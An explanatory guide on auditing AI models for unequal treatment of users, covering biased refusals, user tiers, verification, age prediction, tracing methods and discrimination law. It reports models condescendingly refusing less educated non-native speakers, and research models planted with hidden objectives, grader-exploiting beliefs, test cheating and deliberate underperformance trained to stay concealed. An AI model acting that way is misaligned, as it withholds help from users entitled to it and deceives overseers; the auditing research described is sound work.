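A model can answer every user and still give some of them less accurate answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science, each preceded by a short biography of the user. All three models answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude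 Opus, partial for Llama 3 and not statistically significant for GPT-4.

GPT-4 refused only 0.19% of questions when there was no user biography and 0.03% when the user was a less educated non-native speaker. An audit of refusals alone would have suggested that GPT-4 was slightly more helpful to these users, even though its answers to them were less accurate.

Claude Opus declined almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when the prompt included no user biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, drugs and the 9/11 attacks. It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so lack of knowledge can't explain this. In one refusal it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues read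 the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated users.

They suggest that training on human ratings may have taught the model to withhold an answer that might mislead someone. If so, the caution was intended, but the model also applied it to people it was never meant for. They also suspect that the training data contained prejudice against non-native speakers. The experiment tested neither explanation.

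The biographies may exaggerate the effect, since a model wrote most of them and models tend to caricature. The researchers also adapted real biographies of PhD students from the United States, Iran and China. With these, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed similarly for all three countries, while Claude still did worse for Iranians. However, these users were also highly educated, so the comparison doesn't show whether realism or education made the difference.

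These models are now obsolete, and newer results do not simply repeat the pattern. In the smoking study, most models gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices, and GPT-5.2 was more restrictive in English than in Swahili. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but an auditor can't assume that the least educated users, or those who write in less common languages, will get the worst service. It is safer to test both ends of each scale, along with a user who reveals nothing.

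An auditor investigating refusals should ask the developer which parts of the conversation the component that issues refusals receives. If a classifier receives only the latest request, a biography given ten messages earlier cannot affect it, so any difference in refusals must have another cause. If it also receives stored memory, the artificial introductions in these experiments resemble real use, because the product carries users' details from one conversation to the next.

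### Political requests

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in late 2025, but they define unequal treatment differently. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests on opposite sides of an issue, such as one to argue for the Republican approach to health care and one to argue for the Democratic approach. A grading model compares the two answers, and the pair counts as uneven if one answer is more thorough, more willing or better supported. The test has separate scores for refusals and for acknowledging opposing views.

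OpenAI tests each topic with several wordings of a question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It grades every answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without good reason. A model that dismissed both sides equally could do well on Anthropic's comparison but badly on OpenAI's test.

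Neither test isolates the effect of who is asking. Anthropic's pairs don't state the user's politics, so they would miss a model that, like GPT-3.5, reacts to a mismatch between the user's politics and the request. OpenAI's slanted wordings suggest the user's views, but they also change the request. A developer could therefore report good results on both tests even if its model refused a liberal who wanted the conservative case for a debate class.

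*Framing the Narrative*, a 2026 study that gave models user profiles, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 declined more questions from apparent conservatives. There are at least two possible explanations. The model might be less helpful to conservatives whatever they ask, or it might refuse requests that do not fit the user's profile. An auditor can tell these apart with the crossed design, sending each side's request from each side's user. OpenAI has in effect declared the intended behavior by instructing models, in its spec, not to guess a preferred slant from hints about the user.

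### One model under two sets of safeguards

With user tiers, the developer intends a user's identity to matter. The most prominent example is Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, it made Fable available to everyone. Fable's classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to tell users about every switch, although Fable also had the hidden limit on AI research. Mythos went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

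The newest versions work the same way, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes gaps between their scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. An auditor can therefore compare the two products to see roughly how much the safeguards lower scores, without having to allow for differences in training. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on a coding benchmark and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a science benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. This smaller gap could easily be random error, since the standard error on the same benchmark was 3.5 to 4.5 points for the earlier models.

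Counting refusals would miss most of the effect, because Fable's users usually get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. The auditor should record which model replied and grade the reply.

An average can also hide how heavily the safeguards affect some users. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. If 2% of sessions came from biologists and the system switched all of them, along with 3% of all other sessions, the average would still be just under 5%. Something like this was probably happening, because Fable 5 initially handed over most requests about biology and chemistry.

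Since then the company has narrowed the safeguards, but its figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches. The later Fable 5.1 announcement gives the same figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These quantities differ because the first may include switches that the safeguards were supposed to make. The announcement also reports a 60% reduction for cybersecurity, in one place for false positives and in another for interventions per Claude Code session. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable to look for software vulnerabilities.

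An auditor needs to know how many requests the old and new classifiers each flag from the same set, all of which the current rules allow. The developer should break both counts down by occupation or subject as well as by language. A relative reduction is of little use without the starting rate, since an 85% cut could take the rate from 40% to 6% or from 2% to 0.3%.

### What verification unlocks

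One company can have several kinds of verified user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cyber safeguards. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for biological research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. An auditor can check that each programme changes only the safeguards it is meant to change by sending biology requests from an account in the cyber programme and security requests from an account in the life-sciences programme. The ordinary safeguards should apply in both cases.

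Whether a user pays for a plan or gets it free is another separate matter. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted places for research groups whose principal investigator works at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists who joined were still limited to Opus models for their research, so an auditor would learn nothing about the life-sciences programme by comparing them with ordinary subscribers.

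OpenAI also limits its least restricted cyber models to vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Biologists outside these institutions cannot join, whatever their credentials. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

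An auditor can test what verification changes by sending a fixed set of requests from one account before and after approval, which would hold the person, plan and account history constant. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon. The auditor should also send the same requests at the same times from a second account that stays unverified, in case the developer updates a classifier in between.

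The auditor also has to confirm that the account is still in its tier on the day of the test. Anthropic limits Red Team Access, the second of its three cyber tiers, to 75 users per organisation and the highest tier to 25. Anthropic says that if an organisation using the API exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit. An audit run during that period would test the ordinary safeguards.

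### Who can pass the check

The verification requirements are part of the designed difference, even though they appear on a different page from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that the company accepts original photo documents from most governments but rejects photocopies, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences. Someone waiting for a replacement card may therefore have to wait for access. OpenAI also sometimes asks for government identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company can't make exceptions.

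Higher tiers favour established organisations. A small security-testing firm without the usual industry credentials can still apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access, but its business registration must be at least a year old and it needs two testers with recognised certifications. These conditions have an obvious purpose, but they also exclude some competent people, and the developer should know how many.

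A user's country can affect their access to a model. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic worked with the US government to widen access. In June 2026 the government blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, because it had no immediate way to check who its users were.

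In early October 2026, Anthropic also listed reasons it might exclude an organisation from the cyber programme. They included the organisation's legal environment, the risk that somebody could compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria could lead directly to a low approval rate in some countries. A later version of the page omits the list, so it is unclear whether the criteria still apply. An auditor should ask for the criteria in force on the test date and the reasons for individual rejections.

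A tier's membership can change while its safeguards stay the same. From 15 December 2026, the lowest cyber tier will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. Organisations without the staff to make the change could drop out. An auditor who saw a group's refusal rate rise in January 2027 would first check how many of its members were still verified.

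### Splitting a gap into tier membership and treatment

User tiers can produce a large gap in refusal rates between groups even when the model treats everyone within a tier alike. Suppose a model refuses security requests from verified users 5% of the time and from unverified users 60% of the time. If 80% of users in group A are verified but only 40% in group B, the average refusal rate across users is 16% in group A and 38% in group B.

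| Source of refusals | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | 80% × 5% = 4% | 40% × 5% = 2% |
| Unverified users | 20% × 60% = 12% | 60% × 60% = 36% |
| All users | 16% | 38% |

The model refuses group B 22 percentage points more often overall, but there is no gap within either tier. An auditor who compares overall rates will correctly report a 22-point gap, while one who sends paired prompts within each tier will correctly report no gap, so a reader needs both numbers.

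To separate the two parts, let w be the share of a group in a given tier and r the group's refusal rate there. The auditor calculates two quantities for each tier:

membership part = (w_B − w_A) × (r_A + r_B) / 2

treatment part = (r_B − r_A) × (w_A + w_B) / 2

The membership and treatment parts, summed over all tiers, add up to exactly the total gap. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. In the example, the membership part is (0.40 − 0.80) × 5 = −2 points for the verified tier and (0.60 − 0.20) × 60 = 24 points for the unverified tier, for a total of 22 points. The treatment part is zero because the refusal rates match within each tier.

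Changing group B's figures, with group A as before, shows how the parts can combine:

| Group B | Total gap | Membership | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% verified; refused 5% (verified) and 60% (unverified) | 22 points | 22 | 0 |
| 40% verified; refused 5% and 70% | 28 points | 24 | 4 |
| 90% verified; refused 10% and 70% | 0 points | −5.75 | 5.75 |

In the last row, the model refuses members of group B more often in both tiers, but the overall refusal rates are equal at 16% because a larger share of group B is verified. An audit that compared only the overall rates would pass the model.

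The split depends partly on which group's tier shares are used as weights. In the middle row, unverified members of group B face 10 extra points of refusals. Weighting this gap by group A's unverified share gives a treatment part of 2 points, and weighting it by group B's share gives 6. The formula above uses the average of the two shares, which gives 4. An auditor should choose the weights in advance and also report the plain gap within each tier, which doesn't depend on the weights.

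These calculations assume that both groups send the same requests. That holds in a designed test but not in usage records, where one group may ask for exploit code more often. With usage records, the auditor should treat each combination of tier and subject as a separate category and apply the same formulas.

A gap that comes entirely from membership is not automatically acceptable. In the original example, the model helps 62% of group B and 84% of group A, a ratio of 0.74, which would fail the four-fifths rule that US guidance applies to hiring. The auditor could still report the rule itself as "declared and as described". The next thing to explain is why half as many people in group B are verified, and for that the verified share can be broken into steps:

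verified share = share eligible × share of those who apply × share of those who pass × share whose access is switched on

Suppose 80% of eligible people in each group apply, and everyone who applies passes the identity check and gets access. If everyone in group A is eligible but half of group B is not, because they lack an accepted document, the verified shares are 80% and 40%. That gap comes from a requirement the developer chose. The shares would also be 80% and 40% if everyone in both groups were eligible but the check rejected half of group B's applicants. If software that compares selfies with identity photos caused those rejections, the gap could be a learned bias in the identity check, which prompting the AI model would not reveal.

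The auditor should therefore ask for counts at each step, by group, and for waiting times. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days and applications for Red Team Access within two weeks. During the review, applicants keep the ordinary safeguards unless they qualify for a lower tier than the one they applied for, in which case they get access to that tier. Anthropic's identity page lists reasons why a check can fail, such as a blurry photo or an expired document, but gives no failure rates, overall or by group.

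Privacy promises may make those rates hard to produce. Anthropic says on the same page that it uses verification data only to confirm identity and to meet legal and safety obligations. A breakdown of failures by sex or nationality might not fit that promise, and identity documents usually don't record race. Auditors could instead recruit volunteers who agree to share their details, have them go through the check, and count the failures in each group.

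### Age prediction

ChatGPT's age prediction assigns users to a tier without their applying for it. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that users get the under-18 version by default when the company is not confident about their age or has incomplete information. OpenAI has thus made clear that it would rather treat an adult as a minor than a minor as an adult, and the burden falls on adults whose age is hard to estimate. These probably include new users, since account age is one of the signals the system uses.

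Topics and times of use are signals too, so the system might mistake a teacher who often asks about homework or a nurse who works nights for a teenager. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates. If the system gave the teenage version to 5% of adults in one group and 20% in another, and 60% of those adults in the first group and 30% in the second verified their age, then ChatGPT would still treat 2% of all adults in the first group and 14% in the second exactly as it treats teenagers.

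An auditor should ask for the share of adults the system restricts, the share of those adults who later verify their age, and the share of minors it misses, each by group. All three matter because a developer can restrict fewer adults by letting more minors through. Records of completed verifications are a poor basis for the first figure because they leave out adults who gave up or never noticed the restriction. A panel of volunteers whose ages the auditor knows would give a better estimate.

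The same panel can show whether the restrictions apply only to their declared subjects. OpenAI lists areas where the model should take extra care with teenagers, including self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and substances, and body image. An adult in the teenage version might therefore get a different answer about extreme dieting, but should get the same answer about a tax return. OpenAI also promises not to condescend to teenagers. Refusal rates don't measure condescension, so someone would have to read the answers and judge their tone, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues did with Claude's refusals.

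## How to trace a difference to its source and classify it

A crossed test can show that a refusal rule raises the refusal rate for unverified users of one dialect by an extra 12 points, but not where the extra refusals come from. To find their source, the auditor rules out the layers of the system one at a time. An auditor with ordinary accounts can often tell whether a difference comes from the product or from the model inside it, but usually needs the developer's records to learn whether anyone decided on it.

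### What an auditor can check from outside

The easiest check is to send the same requests through the app and the API. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in its products and states that the API was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described different symptoms. An auditor who ran the same coding tasks through the API would have seen no decline and could have ruled out a change in the model.

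If a gap appears in both the app and the API, the auditor can rule out layers that exist only in the app, such as age prediction. Classifiers could still be the cause, because a developer can run them on API traffic too. The comparison is informative only if the model version, reasoning setting and system prompt match.

The auditor can then repeat the requests from accounts in different tiers. In the dialect example, the gap appeared only among unverified users, which suggested that its cause depended on verification status.

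Another check is to remove the suspected trigger from the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that automates this. The agent reads 30 responses to one prompt, picks out something unexpected, and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

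Such edits can also reveal side effects of an instruction. In another investigation, a model invented a file name because its system prompt required a reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model replied that the file was missing. Whoever wrote the rule presumably meant only to keep replies short.

These edits, like paired prompts, show what a behaviour depends on but not why. Karvonen and colleagues make no claim about the training data behind the behaviours they explain. If the developer has published the weights, an auditor can also run the model without any of the surrounding layers, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1.

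### What takes the developer's help

If the developer cooperates, the auditor can switch off classifiers and system prompts one at a time and repeat the test after each change. During the Claude Code investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines of the system prompt and found that an instruction to keep replies short had lowered coding performance by 3%. Anthropic's earlier tests of that instruction had shown no problem.

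Switching off one layer can be misleading if two layers do the same job. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests with its classifier on and 58% with it off. The classifier might be doing almost nothing, or it might be flagging requests that the model would have refused anyway. The developer can find out which by running the classifier alone on the same requests and counting how many it flags.

If the gap remains after every outer layer is removed, it comes from the trained model. The developer can then test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A gap that exists before post-training must have begun in pretraining, although post-training may have widened it, while one that appears only afterwards suggests post-training as the source. A model that has only been pretrained continues text instead of answering questions, so the auditor needs to rewrite the requests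 as passages for it to complete. Stage-wise diffing, a method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, also separates the effect of new training data from that of changes in the model. It requires the checkpoints and their training data, so outsiders can rarely use it.

The best public example of tracing through training records concerns a harmless habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found the cause. They sorted responses by user setting and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses had about 78 times as many mentions each as those in the rest of ChatGPT. Staff then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2%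 of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

The reward signal explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not those elsewhere. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. The company had designed a playful personality, the model had learned to mention goblins, and the habit had spread to conversations with people who never chose that personality. An outsider could have discovered that the mentions clustered in Nerdy conversations by testing each personality, but could not have discovered the reward signal that caused this.

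Auditors can check training records for what a model learned from and decision logs for what people intended. An instruction to human raters to mark down answers that give minors drug names would be evidence of intent. Lower scores for those answers from a reward signal would be evidence of intent only if somebody had designed the signal to produce them.

| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
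| App and API, with matching settings | Gap only in the app | The model as the sole cause |
| App and API, with matching settings | Gap in both | Layers that exist only in the app, as the sole cause |
| Accounts in different tiers | Same gap in every tier | A rule tied to the tier, in most cases |
| Suspected trigger removed | Gap remains | That trigger as the sole cause |
| Classifier or system prompt switched off | Gap remains | That layer as the sole cause |
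| Checkpoint from before post-training | Gap already present | Post-training as the sole source |
| Checkpoint from before post-training | No gap | Pretraining as the sole source |
| Decision logs from before the audit | A document orders the gap | The possibility that nobody decided on it |

### Steering vectors and Diff Mining

Some tools examine the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use one to test whether a decision depends on a concept such as gender, even when the text never mentions it. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to the concept, called a steering vector. They remove any explicit mention of gender from, say, a loan application, and then change the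 activations directly:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and v̂ is its direction. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal already in the application. The auditor then varies λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2, records the model's decision each time and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score, which should be close to zero if gender should not matter.

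Llama 3.1 8B looked almost fair in an ordinary paired test of credit scoring, where labelling an applicant female instead of male lowered the predicted chance of bad credit by 0.7 points. But its steering score was −5.1, or −4.8 with a vector built from different data. To check whether the score reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the labels with first names. Names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys produced a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction, so the ordinary test had missed a real effect. Including slightly less one-sided names cut the gap to 1.3 points, which suggests that steering measures something close to the extreme case.

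The scores are less reliable for some models. On a task about convicting defendants, one steering vector gave the legal model Saul-7B a racial sensitivity of 19.7 and another gave 4.6. Stating the defendant's race in the prompt produced a gap of 14.7 points in the opposite direction. The method also assumes that the model represents a concept along a single line, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An auditor can use a high score as a reason to look for realistic prompts that produce the gap, but shouldn't report the score as the size of the gap. Since the text stays fixed and no classifier is running, a gap that both methods confirm comes from the model.

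To find out whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) introduced a behaviour, an auditor can use Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it started from. Before choosing each word or part of a word, called a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. For a token v after a text x, Diff Mining calculates

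Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the base model

The auditor runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary texts, looks at the first 30 positions in each, and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. Tokens that recur across these lists suggest what the fine-tuning was about. The method requires the logits of both models, which developers of closed models seldom provide, but it doesn't require access to activations or weights.

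Kocher and colleagues tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The recurring tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" ranked high, and one of the beliefs was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. Colour words appeared with Spanish and multilingual texts, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. An auditor investigating a language gap should therefore include texts in that language.

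The researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only the token "math" would have had trouble guessing that the model reassures users that maths can be difficult. An auditor can therefore use Diff Mining to choose which subjects to test, but still has to find the behaviour with prompts.

### What auditing games found

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit its graders' biases, and three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. In a later game, auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and they classified only one correctly.

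Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) scaled this up in February with *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and training every version not to disclose them. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model with different tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
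|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers with the opening words already written, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In one planted behaviour, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and tools that examine the model's internals did not help. When the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

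Tools failed for several reasons. Agents often ignored them, and never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Agents also sometimes misunderstood good evidence. One tool pointed to the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating.

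How researchers trained a model affected success as much as the tool did. Average success ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour to 22.2% for models trained on examples of it and given stronger training against confessing. The agent also knew that each model was hiding something, which a real auditor would not know. An agent stronger than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

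Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on one narrow subject leaves traces that simple tools can read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviours by several methods and matched how often the models displayed them. One tool, which describes a model's activations in words, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time when researchers had trained it in directly, and 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The tools also generally worked best with a reference model for comparison, which auditors of commercial models often lack.

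*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. A method for finding planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand, ranked the right internal feature first in all six runs. But it used transcripts in which the models were already pursuing the objective, so an auditor would have to find the behaviour before using the method.

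Karvonen and colleagues ran the most relevant test for learned bias, because nobody had planted the behaviours they studied. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and gave it one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. An auditor who finds nothing with such tools therefore has little reason to conclude that the model has no learned bias.

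### Why origin does not reveal intent

Even a perfect tracing tool could not show whether a developer intended a behaviour. If a behaviour is absent from the base model and present after fine-tuning, fine-tuning introduced it, but possibly by accident. OpenAI's models, for example, picked up a habit of mentioning goblins during fine-tuning, although nobody wanted it. A behaviour that comes from pretraining may also be deliberate, because developers choose which documents to include.

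Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares models from different companies. The researchers used it to find a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that Meta's Llama lacked, which they called "Chinese Communist Party alignment". When they suppressed the feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. This is good evidence that the feature controls the refusal. But Anthropic cautions that such features could come from deliberate training or emerge unintentionally from the data, and that the method "does not determine their origin".

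Asking a model about its motives doesn't reliably show where a difference came from. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted hidden objective, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes/no questions, including one about whether it had such an objective. Models trained to conceal a behaviour make the opposite mistake and deny it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested a tool that trains models to report behaviours they acquired in fine-tuning. Across eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control without a hidden behaviour, the reporting rate varied from 100% to zero.

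Models' reports about their own decisions can be partly accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers trained models to weigh the features of a choice in random proportions. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The models may also have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing their own decisions. Accuracy seems to depend on model size. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to give reports that contradicted their choices, while one with 32 billion reached a faithfulness score of 0.83.

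Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has special access to its own workings. They trained two models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Even a model with perfect insight into its workings could only describe what it does. Its only information about what its developer wanted would come from its instructions or training text. An auditor can therefore treat a model's explanation of its behaviour as a lead to test, but not as evidence that the developer chose that behaviour.

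### A decision procedure

The auditor can now combine the test results, the declaration and the causal evidence. Each measured difference goes through these steps:

1. Check that the difference is real. If the interval lies within the margin set in advance, there is nothing to classify. If the data are too imprecise, collect more before going on.
2. Look for a declaration that was in force on the day of the test. If there is none, go to step 4.
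3. Compare the difference with the declaration. If the trigger, size and reach all match, report "declared and as described". If the difference exceeds the text, report "declared but wider or stronger than described", and take the excess through the remaining steps as a separate difference.
4. Find the layer responsible, using every check that the available access allows. If the cause is a software fault, such as a setting that failed to load, ask the developer to fix it and repeat the test. A fault of this kind is neither designed nor learned.
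5. Look for evidence of a decision. If a document from before the audit, or consistent testimony from the staff responsible, shows that the developer chose this difference, report "deliberate but undeclared". Evidence that the developer chose a related rule is not enough.
6. Look for evidence of learning. Report "learned" only if the causal evidence shows how training produced the difference and a search of the relevant records finds no decision to create it.
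7. Otherwise report "undetermined", list the causes that remain possible, and name the evidence that would decide between them.

If a developer withholds its records, the auditor should classify the difference as "undetermined", because withholding records doesn't prove intent either way. This is fairer than assuming bias or policy. Sometimes the records show that staff noticed a learned gap and released the model anyway. If they merely tolerated the gap, the finding is still "learned", and the auditor should add the date they noticed it. If they decided to keep it for a purpose, it became a designed difference on the date of that decision.

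### Two invented cases

The first case continues the dialect example. At step 3, the auditor finds that the difference is "declared but wider or stronger than described" and takes the 12-point excess on to step 4. The app and the API give the same results. When the developer switches off the classifier for an unverified test account, refusals fall to 5% in both dialects, the same as for verified accounts, so the classifier is causing the excess. Its training records show that nearly all the examples in dialect 2 came from a single hacking forum and that people had labelled most of them as attacks. The developer adds harmless requests in dialect 2 and retrains the classifier, leaving everything else unchanged. The excess falls from 12 points to 1. The design documents cover how strict the classifier should be with unverified users but not dialect, and the staff who built it confirm that nobody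 considered dialect. The auditor reports the excess as "learned". With 1,000 requests per cell, the test is too imprecise to show that the remaining 1-point gap is within a 3-point limit, so the repaired classifier needs a larger test.

In the second case, an outside group tests a closed chatbot on eviction disputes. The group sends 1,000 pairs of questions about filing deadlines, which are the same for landlords and tenants. The questions in each pair differ only in whether the user is the landlord or the tenant. The chatbot states the deadline to 65% of landlords and 40% of tenants, and tells the rest to consult a lawyer. The developer's spec and usage policies don't mention the difference.

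The gap is the same in the app and the API, and for free and paid accounts. It disappears when the group deletes the words that identify the user as a tenant. When the group asks the chatbot why it refers tenants to lawyers, it usually answers that its developer told it to protect vulnerable people. The developer declines to discuss its training.

The group has ruled out the app and the payment tier as sole causes, and it knows which words trigger the difference. Someone may have written a rule that sends people at risk of losing their homes to a professional. The model may equally have learned the difference from landlords' forums that give deadlines and tenants' leaflets that recommend legal aid. A classifier or a hidden instruction on the API could also be involved. The chatbot's explanation is consistent with such a rule, but a model without one could easily give the same explanation.

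The group therefore reports the 25-point gap as "undetermined". It asks the developer for its training instructions on legal advice, and for a run with the classifier and any hidden instructions switched off. If the training instructions contain a rule about tenants that predates the audit, the finding becomes "deliberate but undeclared". If the developer refuses, the finding remains "undetermined", although tenants are still told the deadline less often than landlords.

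## When a declared difference is unlawful

A chatbot that states filing deadlines to landlords more often than to tenants may be unfair, but US federal discrimination law does not protect people for being tenants. The law could apply if the chatbot told White tenants the deadline more often than Black tenants. Courts distinguish disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. These categories resemble designed differences and learned bias but do not match them exactly. Many designed differences are lawful, and some learned biases are unlawful even though nobody intended them.

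### Disparate treatment needs no ill will

In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a designed difference was unlawful even though accurate statistics supported it. The department made female employees pay 14.84% more than male employees into the pension fund for the same monthly benefits, because women live longer on average. The Court held that this violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, so they would have taken home less pay without collecting a pension for longer.

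The Court's test was whether the department treated a person in a way that, "but for that person's sex, would be different". Auditors make the same comparison when they use paired prompts. The department also argued that women's pensions cost more, and the Court replied that Title VII has no cost defence. Good faith affected only the remedy. The Court overturned an order to refund past contributions, partly because sensible administrators might have assumed that such plans were lawful.

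A protective motive does not make a declared difference lawful. Workers at Johnson Controls were exposed to lead while making batteries. After eight employees became pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood, the company barred all women from lead-exposed jobs unless they had medical proof of infertility. Fertile men could still choose to take those jobs, despite evidence that lead harms male fertility too. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the policy was explicit sex discrimination, whatever the motive. An employer whose AI careers assistant steered women away from such jobs would have the same legal problem, whether or not the employer had declared the rule.

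### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate impact began with Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids not only overt discrimination but also practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

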